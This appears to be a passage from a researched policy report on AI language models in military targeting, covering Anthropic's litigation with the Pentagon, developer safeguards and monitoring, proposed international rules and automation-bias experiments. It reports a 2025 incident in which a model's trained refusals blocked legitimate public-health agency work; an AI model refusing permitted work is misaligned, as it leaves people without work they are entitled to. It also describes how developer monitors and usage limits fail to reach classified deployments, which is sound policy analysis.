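The two rulings are compatible because they apply different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. In practice, Anthropic remained excluded. The exclusion is narrower than Hegseth's announcement implied, at least as government lawyers described the section 3252 designation in the California case. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for other customers and even, under a general licence, to write software for a military system.

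On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, seventeen former officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, supported the request. They argued that a lawful process would have examined the two uses Anthropic refused, and that the department had not explained why it needed the power to conduct mass domestic surveillance. The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

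Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept its limits. Lin wrote that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes. The litigation will determine how far a government may punish a developer for setting limits, which will affect whether other developers are willing to set their own.

### Can a developer enforce its limits?

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that makes the model inclined to refuse some requests, monitoring software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy that lists what customers have agreed not to do. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has weaker protections. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company told Lin's court that its limits on Pentagon use were purely contractual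 and that it had no technical means of enforcing them.

A contract can still have some effect without technical enforcement. It gives a military lawyer a written rule to cite when someone proposes a forbidden use. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove two such rules, which suggests that it took them seriously. But evidence of a breach would probably be classified, so the supplier might never learn of it and would be unable to act.

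Refusals by the model itself do not depend on discovery. The two courts describe them differently. Deutscher reports that the D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Lin examined a 2025 incident in which the model refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident shows that trained refusals can stop legitimate government work, but not that Anthropic had built its two contractual limits into the model that the Pentagon used.

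Refusals would be a poor safeguard against bad target advice in any case. A model can recognise a request to pick a house to bomb, but it has much less evidence of the purpose when an officer pastes in ten reports on a walled compound and asks for a summary. A relief agency planning a food delivery might send the same request. If the developer trained the model to refuse whenever a text mentioned armed men and buildings, the model would be useless to peacekeepers, journalists and historians. Refusing also wouldn't fix an incomplete summary, because the officer needs one that mentions the market.

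A developer can also influence what a model refuses only before the model is deployed. A model running on a military system does not change, and Anthropic cannot update it remotely. The company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before use. This protects commanders from a sudden shutdown, which was Michael's original fear, but it also means that a developer who learns of a dangerous pattern of use cannot correct the model without the customer's cooperation.

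Developers would have difficulty detecting such a pattern. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. A former senior military official who worked on deploying AI in combat told Defense One that the companies probably had only one or two people on site to help users, if any, and could not give units the support they needed to understand when the tools work. The official called the process almost a "journey of discovery for the government". OpenAI's employees with security clearances may see more, but the company has not published how many there are or what they can inspect.

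The Venezuela episode showed that developers take a risk when they ask questions. A private enquiry to a contractor became part of the government's case for excluding Anthropic, and other developers may well decide that it is safer not to ask.

Having a contractor between the developer and the user makes oversight even harder. Anthropic supplied Claude to the military largely through companies such as Palantir, which had accepted the usage policy. Palantir built Claude into Maven and decided what information it received and how its answers appeared on the screen. An officer using Maven had no direct dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic could test Claude thoroughly without testing Maven, so it could miss a fault in the material that Maven passed to the model.

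The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot even cut off a user's access, as the ChatBIT case showed. The same applies to an allied army that holds its own copy. Reflection, one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements, makes open models, so the department may have less need to ask any developer's permission in future.

The most obvious way around a developer's limits is to switch to a rival. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns, but switching took longer than his remark suggested. In early March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September. Vincent reported that the work was still unfinished on September 10 and that Michael promised to complete it by the end of the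 month.

It is unclear exactly when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that everything in Maven had moved "months ago". In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven. Both accounts can be true if Maven moved first and other classified systems followed. But neither establishes which model Maven's users had at a given point in the summer, which investigators would need to know if they examined a strike from that period.

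Michael presented the change as an improvement. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both. He had a strong incentive to say so, and he gave no figures on accuracy. He concluded that the department should never again depend on one model. If the department achieves this, no single developer will have even the roughly seven months of leverage that Anthropic had.

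A limit shared by all the leading developers would be harder to get around, and some of their employees would support one. Workers at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though their employers signed agreements for lawful use. Competition for government contracts makes it costly for any one company to refuse such terms, and the designation raised that cost.

Even without enforcement or access to classified systems, developers can still publish what they have and have not tested a model for. Anthropic's official told a reporter that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. No public account of Maven mentions an on-screen warning about this. Such a warning might have led an officer to check a ranked list against the original files, and it would not have broken any secrecy rule or given the company a veto over any operation.

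## The case for public rules on AI advice in targeting

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over which of them should limit the military use of AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict, would not leave the matter to either. Nor would the Brennan Center, Human Rights Watch or Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons. They differ on how strict the limits should be, but their main argument runs roughly as follows:

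1. AI advice influences whom armed forces kill.
2. Rules written for autonomous weapons do not cover advice.
3. A person's approval at the end can therefore satisfy those rules even when the judgement that mattered took place earlier, in software.

They conclude that states need rules on the advice itself.

### Why a final approval may not be enough

Geairon (2026) writes in *Deciding under algorithms* that AI tools are now used mainly "upstream of the use of force", in planning, targeting and assessing attacks. The usual example of their influence is Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites press reports that Lavender produced tens of thousands of names and that officers spent about 20 seconds on each, often only to confirm that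 the target was male. The Israeli military says its analysts verify such output. Lavender is not a chatbot, so the case is better evidence of the effects of weak checks than of how language models behave.

One objection to such rules is that human staff also influence whom a commander attacks, and no one has proposed a treaty to regulate intelligence officers' memos. The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* concedes part of this, noting that some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties and that commanders treat the result as one source among several. But it also warns that users may be unable to tell how a machine-learning system reached its answer, and that one system's error can spread through a planning process in which several systems build on each other.

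The point about scale is stronger than the point about opacity. A tired analyst may get one target folder wrong, while a model that tends to drop minor details could affect every folder it summarises. Opacity matters less for summaries, because an officer can compare a summary with the ten original reports without knowing how the model works.

AI advice might also save civilians. The ICRC suggests using it to track where civilians are, recognise protective emblems and choose less destructive weapons. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a paper for Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) reply that "imagined benefits" should not outweigh the harm seen in real wars, where the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. Neither side has published error rates with and without AI advice. Central Command's new checks for schools and other civilian buildings suggest that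 some of the benefits are now real, but Central Command has not said how well the checks work.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Software that identifies and selects a target but leaves the attack to a person falls outside that description. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) urges regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

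The law of war already governs every attack, so critics of new rules can argue that the gap does no harm. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* page agrees that this law applies to AI. But the law requires "feasible" precautions and does not specify how many source reports a staff must open. Human Rights Watch proposes a firmer duty, under which an armed force that chose a faster method, and so left itself less time for checking, could not use the lack of time as an excuse. A commander who chose to strike 1,000 targets in a day, for example, could not plead that there were only a few minutes to check each one. A government would probably reply that feasibility also depends on military needs, and that a fast first day may destroy missiles before the enemy can launch them. The principle is attractive, but states have not clearly accepted it.

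The invented case of the walled compound illustrates the third premise. The commander who approved that strike weighed military advantage against civilian harm, but the chatbot had selected which facts were worth passing on. Human Rights Watch objects that such a commander is judging a version of events that they have "no means of testing". The legal assessment may also be moving to AI, since the Brennan Center says the Pentagon has reportedly used AI in Iran to evaluate whether targeting was legal.

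In the compound case, "no means of testing" is too strong, because the commander could have asked for the ten reports. Commanders have always relied on staff work, and that alone does not make their approval meaningless. The premise therefore depends on whether people check when they can, which experiments can answer better than legal argument.

Even if all three premises hold, the military could still write the new rules itself. In the Brennan Center report *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) explain why they would not rely on that. They quote the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who calls opaque AI inside secretive security agencies a "double black box", and add that suppliers' trade secrets make it a triple one.

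President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI illustrates their concern. It required testing and impact assessments for "high impact" uses, which seem to have included software that identifies targets. But agencies could waive safeguards that posed "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" and renew the waivers every year without limit. They also did not have to show Congress their lists of high-impact systems. An outsider could not have told whether the Pentagon was following the rules or waiving them. President Trump issued his own memorandum in June 2026, after Toh and Ayoub wrote.

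Public rules need someone competent to enforce them, and Toh and Ayoub admit that Congress often lacks the information, the expertise and even the incentive to do so. They recommend giving Congress its own science and technology staff.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

One existing duty may extend to AI advice. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own reviews and does not have to publish them.

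"Means" are roughly the equipment a force fights with, and "methods" are the ways it uses that equipment. The ICRC counts AI built into a weapon as a means and AI that influences how a force uses its weapons as part of a method. It says states must review a decision-support system if it is part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use one. For other AI involved in decisions to use force, it recommends reviews as good practice, at a minimum. Governments could dispute that any reviews are mandatory by arguing that a summary is only information, like a map, and that maps do not undergo legal review. The treaty does not mention software, and the ICRC's interpretation is influential but not binding.

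The table applies the ICRC's interpretation to five cases.

| Case | Review needed? | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot approved for memos and job descriptions | No | Staff may start using it for other work |
| The same chatbot, when an officer asks it to summarise reports on a building | Yes, if the armed force expects such use | The state never adopted it for that task |
| Chatbot built into targeting software | Yes | The government may call the software an intelligence tool |
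| Another developer's model in the same software | Yes, a new one | The government may treat models as interchangeable parts |
| New version of the same model | Yes, if it changes the system's function or effects | Nobody knows whether it does until someone tests it |

The second case is the hardest because Article 36 applies when a state decides to acquire or adopt something, and informal decision support involves no such decision. Lawyers cannot review a use that nobody has reported to them. The ICRC's word "expected" helps a little, because a defence ministry that puts a chatbot on its secret network to support operational decisions could hardly claim that it did not expect targeting staff to use it.

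Retraining a language model can change its answers in areas the developer did not mean to touch, so almost any new version might alter the system's effects. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their release, so lawyers could face a new review every few weeks. One solution would be to test each version on the same set of target folders, including some that mention a market once, in the seventh report, and to reopen the legal review only if the new version misses more than the previous one.

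The lawyers would need such test results anyway. Human Rights Watch argues that legal reviews lack an adequate basis when testing cannot keep pace with adoption. A reviewer would be unlikely to find summarising reports unlawful in itself, and would more plausibly approve it with conditions, such as a rule that a summary may never be the only record of civilians at a site.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Article 36 therefore does not bind the United States, whose use of chatbots in targeting is the best documented. The Pentagon reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy, so it also decides whether software that gives advice counts as a weapon.

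All NATO members except the United States and Turkey are parties to Additional Protocol I. If the ICRC is right, British lawyers might have to review a language model in their version of Maven, while American lawyers would have no treaty duty to review the same model. The ICRC also cites the duty to respect the Geneva Conventions, which binds every state, but only to support its softer recommendation about good practice.

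### What current instruments cover

The most advanced international talks concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. According to a UN transcript, the chair of the treaty's expert group reported that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft of that report, which called for human judgement and control, tests in realistic and varied conditions, and systems whose operation people can predict, trace and explain. These would be sensible requirements for a chatbot used by targeting staff, but the draft applied them only to autonomous weapons.

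The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because other objects can change use. Its example is a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service. The draft no longer contained that restriction. Buildings also change use, as the Minab school did, and the danger is the same when a person approves the attack.

The ICRC hoped that the treaty's review conference in November would open negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reports that Russia blocked this and that talks will continue until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak outcome to American opposition. The talks stalled even though action on autonomous weapons had wide support in the UN General Assembly,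 as Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records. A treaty on AI advice would start with much less support.

The General Assembly has adopted separate resolutions on military AI in general, including AI that gives advice. Resolution 79/239, from December 2024, supported applying international law to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Resolution 80/58, a year later, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the UN discussions, which include these exchanges, as adding a new forum. These resolutions do not bind states, and the exchanges were for comparing positions rather than negotiating limits.

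Outside the UN, governments have held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a "call to action", and the second, in Seoul in 2024, a "blueprint for action". Neither is binding. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, signed the closing declaration, and that the United States and China did not.

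The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is more practical. Governments that endorse it say that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses, that they should test it for those uses, and that training should reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own evidence shows it is wrong. Human Rights Watch complains that such initiatives use the word "responsibility" abstractly and risk obscuring states' existing duties. That seems a little harsh on this declaration, since well-defined uses and testing are close to what the ICRC wants, but the declaration is weak because nobody enforces it.

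The US House Armed Services Committee has proposed extending Directive 3000.09 to AI that would "materially influence" decisions on force. The proposal addresses the gap in the second premise. A bill from Senator Peter Welch, the Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation Act, would require the Pentagon to submit annual risk assessments. Toh and Ayoub consider the bill a starting point. They want Congress to write the safeguards in Biden's memorandum into law and limit waivers to one year. Each waiver would require a specific and serious security reason and a plan for bringing the system into compliance.

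### The proposed rules and the practical objections

The ICRC would restrict decision-support systems to the tasks and settings they have been tested for. The tests should include civilians who behave realistically and an enemy who tries to deceive the system, and users should receive a record of what the tests did not cover. A Pentagon official could object that a chatbot has thousands of uses and that a newer model would replace it before the tests were finished. The ICRC itself points out that data gathered before a war can quickly become unrepresentative once the fighting starts.

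The armed forces would need to test only the few uses that feed into targeting, such as summarising reports and ranking targets, rather than thousands. They could forbid other uses in targeting until those have been tested too. Staffing is a more serious obstacle. Toh and Ayoub report that Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons, and that the Pentagon has relied on Scale AI, one of its language-model suppliers, to develop a framework for testing such models.

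**Logs** would be cheaper and are probably the easiest of the proposals to defend. Guyot and Moyes want states to make AI targeting functions traceable, which for a chatbot would mean keeping the request, the material supplied, the answer and the model version. Commanders could reasonably worry that enemy spies would try to steal these records, and that officers who fear an investigation would go back to using their private phones. But staffs already keep target folders, which are equally secret. With a log, investigators could quickly establish whether a language model had handled the Minab entry.

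The ICRC also recommends "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. A rule could set a minimum review time, though the ICRC does not propose one. If every target needed 30 minutes of one person's attention, twenty people on twelve-hour shifts could review 480 targets a day, about half of Maven's reported daily output before it had language models. The military objects that a mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes. An exception for such targets would meet that objection, since a half-hour delay matters little for a building that has been on file for years. However, a minimum time would not ensure that reviewers read the evidence, and requiring them to open the original reports might achieve more.

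Proposals for a ban vary widely. Human Rights Watch wants armed forces to stop basing targeting decisions on AI of any kind, chatbots included, until states agree on safeguards. Guyot and Moyes would halt the use of such systems as a basis for target recommendations. The ICRC would rule out only certain uses, such as any role in nuclear command and control, or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.

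The military objection to a moratorium is that rivals would not observe it and nobody could verify whether they did, because outsiders cannot see what software a headquarters uses. A moratorium would also be hard to word. A ban on recommending targets would not stop a chatbot from summarising reports on a target that a person had already chosen, so it would miss the compound case. A broad reading of "basis" would cover the summary, but it might also forbid machine translation of an intercepted message or a program that warns of a school at the target's coordinates.

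A narrower rule from the ICRC deals with the summary better. It bars users from relying on AI output as the sole basis for a legal assessment and requires them to compare it with all other reasonably available information. An officer who has to read the ten reports anyway saves little time by asking for a summary, but that may be the right result when the question is who lives or works at a site. The officer could still save time on formatting, translation and the search for related files.

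Human Rights Watch and the Brennan Center also want disclosure. Toh and Ayoub accept that some details must stay secret but argue that the Pentagon should publish unclassified summaries of what its AI systems do, whether it has tested them and what role contractors play. The Pentagon could reply that an enemy could learn from even a summary which systems to deceive. That concern is reasonable for sensor settings or database contents, but less so for the fact that staff use AI to sort targets, which Central Command's commander announced during the Iran campaign.

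Finally, the ICRC wants **reviews after operations**, with a procedure for suspending an unreliable system until someone has fixed and retested it. To a commander mid-campaign, a suspension would look much like the sudden loss of service that Emil Michael feared from Anthropic. It would do less damage if the armed force suspended the system for one task at a time and kept enough trained people to do that task without it.

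## Do military users check the advice they are given?

Critics of AI advice in targeting say a person's approval means little if they do not check the machine's output. Defenders reply that trained officers do check. Experiments can test both claims, but few have involved soldiers, and hardly any have studied soldiers using chatbots.

People can follow a machine's advice against their own evidence (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion).

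Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an officer lists a bus depot as an ammunition store because the software labels it as one, even though the photograph shows buses. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an officer reads a summary of ten reports, sees no mention of civilians and looks no further. Some of the reported over-reliance at Minab was also of this kind, since staff expected Maven to flag stale records.

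Both automation bias and algorithm aversion have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own mistaken judgement. Training crews to distrust automated systems might therefore have helped prevent the Patriot accidents, but it would not have addressed the error on the Vincennes.

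### The aircraft experiments

The most direct evidence on military users comes from an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn designed for the general public. In 2022, they surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

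After five practice rounds with feedback, each person played ten scored rounds, with either ten or seven seconds to identify each aircraft. The first five scored rounds were easier, and a careful person could work out the answer from the picture. In some of the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden. After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from a supposed teammate and could change their answer. In some rounds, they received no recommendation and could not change their answer. The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. The experimenters decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

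Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience with it into one index. Their main finding was that people in the middle of the index changed their answers most often after AI advice. The rate was about 20 percent at the bottom, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. These differences are modest, and changing an answer is not always a mistake. But if the pattern holds in the armed forces, the sudden arrival of GenAI.mil may have made many people more likely to trust AI too much by moving them from knowing nothing about it to knowing a little.

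In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main results cover only the easier rounds with AI advice.

| Result | Cadets | Public | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
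| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | The same rounds |
| Adjusted probability of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong |

The adjusted probabilities are higher than those in the first row because they leave out the rounds in which the advice was right. They also adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

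The second row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 516 is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets should have received any AI advice. The advice was right in about half of those, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe, since they got 77 percent of their practice rounds right. More probably, many cadets had the right answer from the start, the AI agreed, and keeping that answer was counted as rejecting the advice. If so, the experiment does not support the paper's conclusion that algorithm aversion is more common than automation bias.

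Suppose an AI tool gives an analyst 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. The analyst would switch to the wrong answer about 4 times at the cadets' adjusted rate and about 9 times at the public's.

Those numbers would be too low if all 1,000 recommendations contradicted the analyst's first view. The published rates include rounds in which wrong advice matched a wrong first answer, so participants had no right answer to give up. If participants' first answers in the easier rounds were right as often as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer about 11 percent of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, and the public about 35 percent. Analysts would then accept about 5 of the 50 wrong recommendations if they behaved like the cadets, or about 18 if they behaved like the public. On this rough estimate, the cadets compare better with the public than the published rates suggest, because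 their rate rises much less.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all cadets about AI and how to use it responsibly. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public sample on AI knowledge. They were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but less likely to think AI is more accurate than people.

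However, the AI background index did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for the other differences. Something other than knowledge of AI may have protected the cadets. They could have taken a military task more seriously, or had more practice at making quick decisions and sticking to them.

They were also much better at the task. The public sample got only 52 percent of practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little evidence of their own to weigh against the advice, so following it may be reasonable. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, which made no significant difference, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

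The three-year gap between the surveys is another weakness. The public answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025, when many had. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is fair, but the second is less convincing for university-educated people under 26, who were probably among the first to use ChatGPT.

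Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. The description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, and in ordinary life it would be, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. The result could help the armed forces choose how to label their tools, but officers who pay attention to such labels will be safer only if the labels are true.

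### When people cannot see the right answer

In the easier aircraft rounds, a cadet could check the advice by looking at the picture again. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants could check it only against their memory. Acting as drone operators, they briefly saw eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and the participants decided whether to fire a missile.

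In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their decision on whether to kill in 61.9 percent. Their first answers had been right 72.1 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. Those who changed their minds were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have given in while still unsure. People who had first identified civilians were somewhat less likely to change their minds than people who had first identified enemies.

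The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. The large difference from the West Point results still makes sense, because people resist bad advice best when they can consult the evidence, and these participants had only a fading memory of it.

A three-month study of 62 US military cadets comes closer to the situation of an officer with an AI adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had the cadets work on command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant, which helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war in which saving more soldiers meant losing more civilians. The assistant first recommended, in writing, the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

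Thirty of the 62 cadets moved towards the option the assistant first recommended. The robot assistant persuaded 20 of 41 cadets and the human assistant persuaded 10 of 21, about the same proportion. When the assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed their answers again. Slightly more than half of the 30 ended up where they had started.

A short written recommendation shifted the answers of about half the cadets. This is not automation bias in the strict sense, because the dilemma has no correct answer. Every cadet also received the two recommendations in the same order, and none answered again without advice, so having to reconsider may explain some of the shift. Even so, weighing soldiers against civilians is much closer to the judgement commanders must make under the law than recognising a tail fin is.

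### Chatbots and fluent advice

The aircraft task also differs from ordinary chatbot use because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. An officer who pastes ten reports about a compound into a chatbot usually hasn't yet formed a view that the summary could contradict.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let some participants consult a chatbot whenever they liked. The participants did not know that the researchers had set the chatbot to give the tempting wrong answer, in a confident tone, on some of the problems.

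People without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the problems right. People with access to it got 71.0 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent right when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

The rise in confidence suggests that most people did not know the AI was wrong, although Defense One reported the experiment as evidence that people rely on AI "even when they know it's wrong". The 79.8 percent figure is also not directly comparable with the cadets' 8.3 percent, because it covers only people who chose to ask the AI, and those who were already sure of an answer had less reason to ask. The experiment does show that many people will accept a wrong answer that they could have checked with a minute of arithmetic.

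Professionals who form their own view first do better, but not as well as the cadets. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. The advice helped overall, raising accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

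In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the cited sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. But citations are the usual remedy proposed for hallucination, and here they seem to have made some wrong answers more convincing.

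There is little evidence that fluent prose is what leads people to accept wrong advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but found no studies that had tested it directly. The review also describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists only a suggested category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the very experienced. A label without any prose can therefore greatly reduce accuracy when it comes from a source that people have learned to trust.

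Fluent text may remove clues that a careful reader would use. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that a language model "washes away signals about who the author is". An intelligence officer may know that one source exaggerates and that another rarely mentions civilians because nobody asks about them. A summary written in a single style makes their reports look equally reliable.

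Not every study finds heavy reliance on AI advice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI tool that was wrong in 120 of them. Only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, where researchers could not tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's help. This suggests that the doctors were not copying from it. However, the pathologists had a good independent source in the tissue image, and the doctors had one in the patient, while an officer reviewing a target file may have only the file.

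Doctors also ignore good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. Officers in some armed forces may similarly fail to use good advice from AI assistants, at least at first.

### Training, time and volume

The West Point result is the best evidence that training can solve the problem, but a trial with doctors in Pakistan is the best evidence against this. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports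 that this group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other, after adjustment.

That average covers all six cases. If the three with flawed advice account for the whole effect, the loss on each was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants chose to consult the chatbot, so some doctors counted in the average may never have seen the bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped a good deal, but clearly not enough to prevent the loss.

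The two results are easier to reconcile if the effort of checking matters more than the training. A cadet needed a few seconds to compare an aircraft with the guide, while a doctor had to think through an entire case again. An officer checking a chatbot's summary has to read the reports that the summary was supposed to replace.

At 1,000 targets a day, a staff of twenty has about 14 minutes for each, but reading ten reports at three minutes each takes half an hour. Training may make an officer want to read them all, but the officer would still be 16 minutes short. A former senior military official told Defense One that the pressure to find more targets grows as a war goes on, because the prepared list starts to run out after about two weeks. The targets that staff find in a hurry would then be the ones that had received the least earlier review.

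The experimental evidence on time pressure is more mixed than this argument suggests. The cadets had ten seconds or less for each identification and still did fairly well. In Shaw and Nave's study, participants given 30 seconds per problem followed wrong advice 72.3 percent of the time, about as often as those with no limit (74.6 percent). But the limit made it harder to find the right answer. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on problems where it was wrong fell from 20.4 to 12.1 percent. A hurried officer may sense that a summary is wrong but have no time to work out what is missing.

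No study has properly tested how well people check AI advice when they have a large volume of cases to get through. The cadets played ten scored rounds, the Pakistani doctors saw six cases and the physicians in the skin disease study answered 16 questions each. None of them worked a night shift with dozens of files still to review. Long use could also erode the skills needed to check advice. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopy performed worse without it. In March 2026, Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring its own users for such effects.

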